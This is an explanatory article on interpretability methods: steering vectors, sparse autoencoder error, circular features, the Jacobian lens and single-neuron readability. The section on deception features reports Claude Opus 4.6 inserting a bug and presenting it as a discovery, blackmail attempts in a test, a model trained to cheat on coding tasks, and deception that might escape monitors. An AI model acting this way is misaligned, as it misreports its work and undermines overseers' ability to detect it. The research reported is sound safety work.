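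The proof approximates the effect of a small steering vector v on the next-token scores as Jv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive each score is to each number in the activation. If a nonzero vector u satisfies Ju = 0, then J(v + u) = Jv, so v and v + u have the same effect under this approximation. This also holds for any multiple of u, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

Suppose the later layers ignore the third number of a three-number activation. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) then have the same effect on the output, although their cosine similarity is only 0.20.

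The proof requires directions that don't affect the model's output. To look for them, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured Llama 3.1 8B's activations on 200 prompts and found that they varied along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But 200 activations can't vary along more than 199 dimensions, so most dimensions would appear unused in any model. Also, a dimension along which activations rarely vary may still affect the output, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't proved otherwise.

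In their main experiment, they added random perpendicular vectors to the steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness. Classifiers scored the answers for each trait, and these scores changed little, by at most 0.19 standard deviations on average with ten random vectors. But the next-token scores did change. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the perpendicular vector moved them about as far as the steering vector had. The perpendicular directions therefore affected the model, even if they had little to do with the trait.

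Adding a perpendicular vector changed the scores less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. Venkatesh and Kurapath find this reassuring, but simple geometry would explain it. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moves the end point by one length, while replacing the vector with a random one moves it by about 1.41 lengths. If the model responded equally to all directions, the ratio of the first effect to the second would therefore be about 0.71. The ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, so only Llama shows some sign that certain directions matter less.

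Steering can show that a direction is enough to change a behavior, but not that the model normally uses that direction to produce it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' vectors for evil support this conclusion, because they had similar effects on OLMo although they pointed in different directions.

When two vectors steer a model identically, the difference between them may not matter for control, but it matters when a developer also uses one for monitoring. For example, on the activation (0, 0, 2), the vector (1, 0, 0) gives a projection of 0, while the vector (1, 0, 5), scaled to length 1, gives 1.96. One vector can therefore indicate that a trait is present when the other does not, so a vector that steers well still needs a separate test as a monitor.

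## What the features leave unexplained

When researchers clamp an SAE feature, they save the reconstruction error and add it back, because the model works noticeably worse without it. That error is information that the model uses but no feature describes. Even when the reconstruction is good, the features leave out other things, such as how concepts relate to one another and what the model does with them.

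### Two ways to measure the gap

The usual measure is variance explained. It compares the average squared reconstruction error with the average squared distance of the activations from their mean:

variance explained = 1 − average ‖x − x̂‖² / average ‖x − x̄‖²

Variance explained is based on squared lengths, so it makes the gap between an activation and its reconstruction look small. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance. At 65%, the typical error is √0.35, or about 59%, of the activation's typical distance from the mean. At 90% it is still 32%, and at 99% it is 10%.

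The second measure is the rise in prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation while the model runs. Researchers often report this as a percentage of the damage done by a cruder change, such as setting the activations to zero. Here is an invented example, in which the last column converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gives the correct next token:

| What the later layers receive | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
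|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 2.0 | 13.5% |
| Reconstructions | 2.4 | 9.1% |
| Zeros | 10.0 | 0.005% |

The SAE recovers (10.0 − 2.4) / (10.0 − 2.0), or 95%, of the loss. The score is this high mostly because replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss so much, to 10.0. If the comparison were a milder change with a loss of 6.0, the same SAE would score 90%.

A much weaker model could also have a loss of 2.4. If making a model ten times larger cuts its loss by 15%, a model with a loss of 2.4 would be about 13 times smaller than one with a loss of 2.0. The features would then account for the smaller model's abilities but leave out much of what makes the larger one better.

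Researchers briefly disagreed about whether SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) summarize the exchange in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. One researcher found that the errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same length. Two follow-ups found that the difference disappeared when the random change pointed from one real activation towards another. SAE errors therefore seem about as harmful as other changes along directions in which activations vary.

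### Concepts too rare to get a feature

Some of the error comes from concepts that have no feature. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept's chance of having a feature depended on how often it occurred in the training text. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to check whether the features capture the model's computations.

Neither measure of the gap would reveal a missing rare concept, because both are averages over ordinary text. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in 100 million and accounts for 20% of the variance on that token. Adding a perfect feature for it would raise variance explained by about 0.0000002 percentage points. That gain is so small that training probably wouldn't produce the feature, and a researcher comparing two dictionaries by their scores couldn't tell which one had it.

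Recent SAEs still lack features for some concepts. Anthropic's SAE for Claude Mythos Preview had no feature for the grader that the model seemed to take into account when it deleted a test file. A concept that has a feature in one dictionary can also go unnoticed, because a dictionary trained with another random seed may lack that feature, and absorption can keep it inactive in some cases where the concept is present.

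### Error that larger dictionaries don't remove

The scaling law for GPT-4's SAEs levelled off well above zero error as dictionaries grew, which suggests that missing features are not the only cause of the error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark call the remaining error "dark matter" and examined it in 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

A linear map, which is one fixed matrix plus a constant, can partly predict the error vectors from the original activations. Fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on 97,000 others, the map accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and about half overall. The length of the error was easier to predict. A linear formula for the squared length accounted for 70% to 95% of its variance.

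Missing features would produce an error that a single matrix can compute from any activation. Suppose an activation extends 3 units along one direction and 2 units along a perpendicular one, and the dictionary lacks the second direction. The error is then the 2 units along the second direction. The matrix that projects this activation onto that direction also gives the error for every other activation.

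Shrinkage explains only part of the linear error. The reconstructions from Gemma Scope were about 10% shorter than the original activations, which would produce some linear error. But if shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would point almost exactly along the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. Engels and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.5.

In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the non-linear part stayed roughly constant when the number of active features was held fixed. This suggests that the features added in larger dictionaries capture some of what was previously linear error. The trend also implies that some linear error would remain even with very large dictionaries, perhaps because parts of the activation are always in use and have no sparse description. In other layers, the non-linear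 part fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, though fewer SAEs were available there.

To test whether the two parts differ in kind, Engels and colleagues took one SAE for Gemma 2 9B and trained a new SAE on each part of its error. The SAE trained on the non-linear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points harder to interpret. They conclude that the non-linear part probably doesn't consist of features that the original SAE has yet to learn. Gaps of five points in the error of a single SAE are modest support for this.

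They also ruled out the simple explanation that the SAE's one-step encoder picks the wrong features. A slower search for the best code with the same number of active features cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely changed the non-linear part.

The model uses information in the leftover to make its predictions. Adding either part back to the reconstruction lowered the prediction loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. Larger dictionaries did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller dictionaries, so a developer who trains a bigger SAE can expect it to do better on average but still do badly on much the same ones.

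### Concepts that need more than one direction

An SAE gives each feature a single direction, but some concepts may need several dimensions. The best-known example is the days of the week, which models can represent as a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for such concepts in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if it can be rotated and shifted so that it splits into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as dog breeds, which can each have their own direction.

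A circle fails both conditions. A point at angle θ has coordinates cos θ and sin θ, which aren't independent, because when the first is 1, the second must be 0. They also aren't limited to being nonzero one at a time, because both are nonzero at most angles.

A circle is useful for arithmetic that wraps around. If the seven days are spaced evenly around it, each step forward is a turn of 51.4 degrees. With Monday at 0 degrees, Saturday is at 257. Moving forward four days adds 206 degrees, which gives 463. Subtracting a full turn leaves 103 degrees, the position of Wednesday.

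An SAE can reconstruct the days of the week without revealing that the model arranges them in a circle. A few directions would be enough to cover the circle, but most days would then need two active features. Because SAEs are trained to use few active features at a time, they favor a separate feature for each day, with neighboring days at a cosine similarity of about 0.62. A researcher would see seven features with sensible labels and a small reconstruction error, but the labels would not show the circle.

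Engels and colleagues based a search method on this tendency. They grouped features with similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and looked for shapes that passed their test. In GPT-2 they found circles for days, months and the years of the 20th century, and in Mistral 7B for days and months. They changed activations on these circles and concluded that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them to answer questions such as which day is two days after Monday.

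Later work complicates both the claim that models arrange some concepts in a circle and the claim that they compute with that circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues as evidence that a model can arrange a concept in a circle without using the circle to compute. According to that study's title, Llama handles cyclic concepts with base-10 addition.

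Gupta and colleagues also asked whether the circle is continuous, with meaningful positions between Monday and Tuesday. The 2024 paper had suggested that it is, because phrases such as "early morning" moved a day's activation towards the previous day. In a separate 2026 study, steering along a smooth curve fitted through the seven days had changed the output smoothly.

When Gupta and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B around the circle of days at layer 2, the output changed in steps, hardly moving near each day and changing quickly between days. The output changed smoothly only when they steered at layer 28, where few layers remain to sharpen the difference.

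They then looked for anything that might occupy the gaps:

- Clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.
- Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours. Steering equally far along a separate direction for early and late changed it by one to two hours.
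- Sentences that were undecided between two days moved the activation towards the center of the circle, along the line for one of the days.
- In web text, the activations formed seven clusters once the researchers had subtracted the effect of the preceding words.

Seven clusters suit SAEs better than a continuous ring because a dictionary can give each cluster a feature, whereas it would have to approximate endless positions on a ring. Uncertainty about the day could even show up as a weaker activation of one day's feature. But Gupta and colleagues note that this may not carry over to colors or other concepts that vary smoothly, since weekdays are discrete. They also caution that researchers don't fully understand why models are less sensitive to changes near some activations, which limits what anyone can conclude from the steps at layer 2.

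### From a list of features to a computation

Even a complete list of active features would not show how the model uses them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) gives the example of a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight". The readout shows that the three concepts are present, but not how the model connects them.

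Researchers use circuit tracing to estimate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output on a single prompt, and they draw these connections as an attribution graph. The features don't add up to the full activations, so the graph also includes error terms, which carry the missing part to later layers. Error terms have no labels, so tracing stops when a path reaches one.

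Small errors can compound along a path. If 80% of the influence on each feature comes from labelled features and the rest from error terms, only about 51% (0.8³) of the influence on the output follows three-step paths made up entirely of labelled features. An error term can also hide important effects that cancel out. If it contains one unknown concept that raises an answer's score by 3 and another that lowers it by 3, its total contribution is zero.

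The dark matter study tested whether features from earlier in the model could account for these errors. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAE outputs from earlier parts of the model predicted only 6–10% of the error. This helps a little, but the study still describes the noise terms in circuit analysis as large. Researchers can use an attribution graph to find a possible route from question to answer, then test it by changing a feature on that route, but the graph can't rule out other routes that run through the error.

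### The concepts a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues approached the problem from the output side. They looked for the concepts that a model is ready to mention, whether or not it does so. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, works in three steps:

1. For each layer, measure how a small change to the activation at one token would change the model's final activations at that token and all later ones.
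2. Average these effects over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix, J, for the layer. Averaging removes effects that are specific to one prompt.
3. Multiply an activation h by J, rescale it as the model normally would, and multiply by the unembedding matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W · norm(J h)

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the short list of highest-scoring words included "spider" at intermediate layers, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

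About 25 J-lens directions were active at a time, and together they never explained more than 10% of an activation's variance. To test whether the rest of the activation could affect the model's answers as much, the researchers split their concept vectors into two components. One was a combination of J-lens directions, which accounted for 6–7% of the variance, and the other was the remainder. They scaled both to the same length and tried to use each to change which item the model named when asked to think of, for example, a sport. The J-lens component put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, and the remainder did so in 5%.

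That result follows partly from the method, since the J-lens selects directions for their effect on words. The reasoning experiments are harder to explain this way. In these, the researchers swapped one intermediate concept for another. Swapping only the J-lens component, which typically held 10–15% of the variance, changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping only the remainder changed it in 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the new concept from re-entering through the J-lens directions.

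A small share of the variance in a concept's vector accounted for most of the vector's effect on the model's reasoning, so an SAE that explains 90% of the variance could in principle miss something equally important in the other 10%.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) is named after a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes through a shared workspace. In the study, Gurnee and colleagues compare the model's processing outside the workspace to the way a reader's brain adjusts posture without the reader noticing. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache discuss that question in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They wrote it while Gurnee and colleagues were still revising the study, partly in response to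 the neuroscientists' questions, so the commentary isn't an independent replication.

### What lies outside the workspace

Much of the model's routine work doesn't depend on these directions. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in both tasks, so its presence didn't show whether the model was using it.

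Sometimes the J-lens doesn't show information that the model is using. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, which requires keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer.

When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find a fact in a passage. But its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell to near zero when they did this over the widest range of layers. SAE features divide in a similar way. Most of them don't align with the J-lens directions, and these mainly concern syntax and bookkeeping.

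Some of what the J-lens leaves unexplained may be due to its own limits. It has one direction per token, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions in a document the model reads) appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear clearly. Its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this is because those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or because the lens can't detect what they hold.

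### When no deception feature is active

An active feature or J-lens direction can be good evidence when it appears as the model makes a decision. In one internal session, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" as the plan changed, and "fake" before the model wrote anything about deception.

The researchers also showed that such concepts can affect behavior. In a blackmail test, the J-lens showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented the situation as fictional. When the researchers removed about 29 directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before the removal.

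Silence is much weaker evidence. Suppose that 10% of the transcripts in some collection involve deception and that a deception feature is active on 5% of the honest ones. The chance that a transcript is deceptive then depends on how many deceptive cases activate the feature:

| Deceptive cases that activate the feature | Chance of deception if active | Chance of deception if silent |
|---|---|---|
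| 80% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 53% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 31% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

At 20%, an active feature triples the estimate, while an inactive one hardly lowers it. In the last row, the feature is unrelated to deception.

Checking more transcripts doesn't necessarily help. If a feature has an independent 20% chance of catching a deceptive model in each transcript, the chance of missing it in all of 20 transcripts is just over 1%. But a feature could also have a 20% detection rate because it responds to one kind of deception and never to the others. It would then miss a model that deceives only in other ways, however many transcripts are checked.

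Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of the model's answers, and it showed almost none for an untampered model. They found no such signal on prompts that didn't involve code, so an auditor who tested only those prompts would have seen nothing wrong with the model.

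They also do not claim that monitoring these directions is enough. If routine computations can bypass the workspace, misbehavior that training has rewarded many times might bypass it too. This is speculative, since nobody has shown it in a model, but if it happens, the deception a model has practised most would be the first to escape monitoring.

Developers can measure a detector's success rate only on deception they already know about. They can plant deception, as in the model that learned to cheat, but planted cases may be easier to detect than ones that arise on their own. They can also test whether the features account for a known case by replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions. If the deception stops while the model otherwise works normally, something in the error term was probably contributing to it. This test requires a known example, so developers can't use it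 to search for unknown deception.

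## The claim that single neurons are already readable

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can often do without SAEs because most of a model's own neurons are already readable. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an American startup that studies the internals of AI models. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found the image-model circuit that they later used to introduce superposition. He now thinks superposition is mostly wrong as an explanation for polysemantic neurons.

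He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Some OpenAI employees received it as a historic breakthrough, while many interpretability researchers were much calmer.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google released in 2014. Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* explains that round shapes push its activation the other way. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of the essay on 30 October added that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

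The new label is better than "cats and cars" because it also accounts for the pool tables. But a broad enough label can cover almost any list. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, all of which Italy produces. "Made in Italy" would explain that neuron only if it also predicted new cases, such as a response to Italian tiles but not to Spanish ones.

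Cammarata has also changed his mind about the 2019 circuit, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. He and Olah had assumed the network stored the car feature in those neurons for later neurons to recover. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit like it.

His strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable. When he added later improvements in network design, without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. Under superposition, we would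 instead expect smaller networks to have more neurons that respond to a mixture of unrelated things. These are image models, though, and language models might behave differently.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new meanings during training that build on those it already has. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". "Diy" contains "iy", and "do it yourself" means the same as "diy", so the neuron's output was probably already useful for predicting what follows the longer phrase. A researcher who sees the neuron only after training finds that it detects both "iy" and "do it yourself", which have no obvious connection.

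| | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| What shares a neuron | Unrelated concepts that rarely occur together | Concepts linked, step by step, to what the neuron already detects |
| Effect of having fewer neurons | More unrelated mixtures | Broader concepts |
| What researchers should do | Train a second model to separate the concepts | Look for the links between them |

The connection between the inputs that activate a neuron can be easy to miss. In a passage quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier language model that responded to "pr", to web addresses in an encoded format and to some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the addresses decoded to "pr" words and the Bengali translated to "pr" words too.

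Links between a neuron's meanings are also easy to invent, because a chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts. A claimed link therefore needs independent evidence, such as training snapshots that show the neuron spreading from one meaning to the next. Cammarata reports seeing this spread wherever he has looked. His observations don't refute the toy models, which did learn to use superposition. How much real networks use it is still an open question.

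### What the percentages count

Cammarata's figures for the large language model Qwen3-32B are for neuron poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, a gate and a second value, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. If the gate is 2 and the output vector is (1, 0.5), the neuron adds (6, 3) when the second value is 3 and (−6, −3) when it is −3. Different texts can produce the positive and negative activations, so each pole can have its own function.

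| Model | Year | What researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | 307,200 neurons | 1.7% interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% with one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles | About 90% with one main job, 7% with two related jobs, 2–4% not yet understood |

The 1.7% and 70% figures both describe GPT-2 XL, so a better model can't explain the rise. Better tools explain some of it, since AI agents now help investigate each neuron, but the standard also changed. The 2023 project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, used the simulation test, which required a label to predict a neuron's activation on every token. The new figures come from judging whether a neuron has one main function.

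A neuron can pass the new test but fail the old one. Suppose its activation is 10 on the 1% of tokens that fit its label, and varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2 on the rest. The label correctly describes every strong activation, but predictions based on it have a correlation of only 0.45 with the true activations, because variation among the weak activations accounts for 80% of the variance.

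Cammarata acknowledges that the result depends on how many weak activations he counts. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In small samples where he considered only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

Counting poles also makes neurons look simpler, because a neuron with a different job at each end counts as two clean poles. If the poles were independent and 90% were clean, 81% of neurons would have one job at each end, and many of those would have two jobs in total. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, therefore warns against comparing 1.7% and 90% directly. A fair comparison would apply the 2023 test to the new labels.

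### Tests of the claim

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper Goodfire published on 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. By the earlier rule of thumb, in which a tenfold larger model has a 15% lower loss, this is like making the model about a third smaller. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on the strong activations, although the weak ones still matter.

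Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one far more important than the rest. Two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways:

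- **Detection:** A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation:** When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
- **Writing new text:** A model used the description to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

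The detection result is the weakest evidence because random text is easy to rule out. The other two tests are harder to pass with a vague description.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely in response to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The two topics look like an arbitrary mixture without that shared effect on the output, and an automatic label based on activating texts didn't mention the name.

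In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. They read the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, which shows only concepts that the model can put into words, so they could have missed other kinds of mixtures. They also found that facts are spread across neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of these neurons represented something related to the fact.

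### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata replies that the exact number matters little. He would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, since they are presumably similar to the network. He also suggests that calling a neuron polysemantic often reflects the observer more than the neuron. The "pr" neuron supports him, but this argument isn't decisive, because he could use it to blame any unexplained mixture on the observer. The simulation and writing tests are a better answer to Nanda, since a loose definition doesn't help a description predict activations.

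Nanda's other objection, he told Hindustan Times, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

Cammarata expects each neuron that researchers understand to make others easier to explain, because it limits what its neighbors could be doing, as in a jigsaw puzzle. Explaining the whole network may therefore be easier than explaining one part of it. He calls this prospect highly speculative. Even Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards, has 442,368 MLP neurons, each with two poles. If researchers could not explain 2–4% of those 884,736 poles, about 18,000 to 35,000 would remain unexplained. The neurons also form nearly 98 billion pairs, so nobody could check every combination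 even if each neuron had a perfect label.

### Pushing every neuron in a model

*Neuron Persona Library* steers Qwen3-8B with each of its neurons separately. The researchers added one neuron's output vector to the residual stream at its layer, asked the model "Who are you?" and then repeated this with the vector subtracted. They started with the vector scaled to 1.25 times the length of a typical activation. If the answer was incoherent, they tried 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5, and used the largest scale that gave a coherent answer. Claude Haiku 5.5 then sorted the answers.

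The model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of the 884,736 answers (3.9%). It said it was a smallpox virus when neuron 271 in layer 7 was pushed up.

A single neuron's output vector can therefore change the identity stated in the model's output, but the steering is very strong. Adding a perpendicular vector 1.25 times as long as the activation turns the activation by 51 degrees and leaves 62% of the original content after rescaling. The published method includes no random vectors of the same length, so we don't know how many strange identities a random disturbance of that size would produce.

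The answers also don't show that these neurons represent characters. The feature that made Claude 3 Sonnet identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge responds to the bridge as a topic. The smallpox neuron may likewise promote words about disease, which the model then uses to complete "I am". Researchers could test this by checking whether the neuron is active when the model plays a character without steering.

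A new name does not imply new traits. The sweep used one question and measured no behavior, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that directions computed from descriptions of a risk-loving person changed how models described themselves but not how they gambled. No person has checked the sweep's labels, and its answers are somewhat unstable. About a third of the answers given under strong pushes changed when the researchers changed only which prompts ran together. When they repeated 580 clear personas in three such arrangements, 536 reappeared.

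### What would change for SAEs

If most neurons are readable, SAEs lose their main advantage inside MLP layers. A list of neuron activations is complete, so it has no reconstruction error, and it doesn't depend on a dictionary size or an SAE's random seed. Circuit tracing would benefit most, because its paths currently end at error terms. Arora and colleagues had already found that neurons are as sparse a basis for circuit tracing as SAE features.

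Neurons would also make it easier to study fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned model has the same neurons as its base version. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the two versions neuron by neuron and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors. They also found that steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A probe therefore remains the better choice for monitoring a known behavior, as it was in the comparisons with SAEs.

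Most of the SAEs and all of the persona vectors described so far work on the residual stream. Far more neurons write to the residual stream than it has dimensions, so superposition would remain there even if each neuron had a single clear meaning. Many different combinations of neuron outputs could also add up to the same persona vector, so researchers would need to trace the model's computation to find which neurons produce the trait.

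Rare concepts would also remain hard to read from single neurons. Even the 12 million live features for Claude 3 Sonnet left out some London boroughs. A model with a few hundred thousand neurons can't have a separate neuron for each such concept, so it has to represent them with combinations of neurons for broader concepts. Researchers would then have to recognize those combinations, which an SAE is meant to do automatically.

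Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, doesn't expect neurons to replace every other tool. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he predicts that researchers will study MLP layers fairly directly but use other methods for attention and the residual stream. For the residual stream, he favors methods that represent a concept with a small group of dimensions instead of a single direction.
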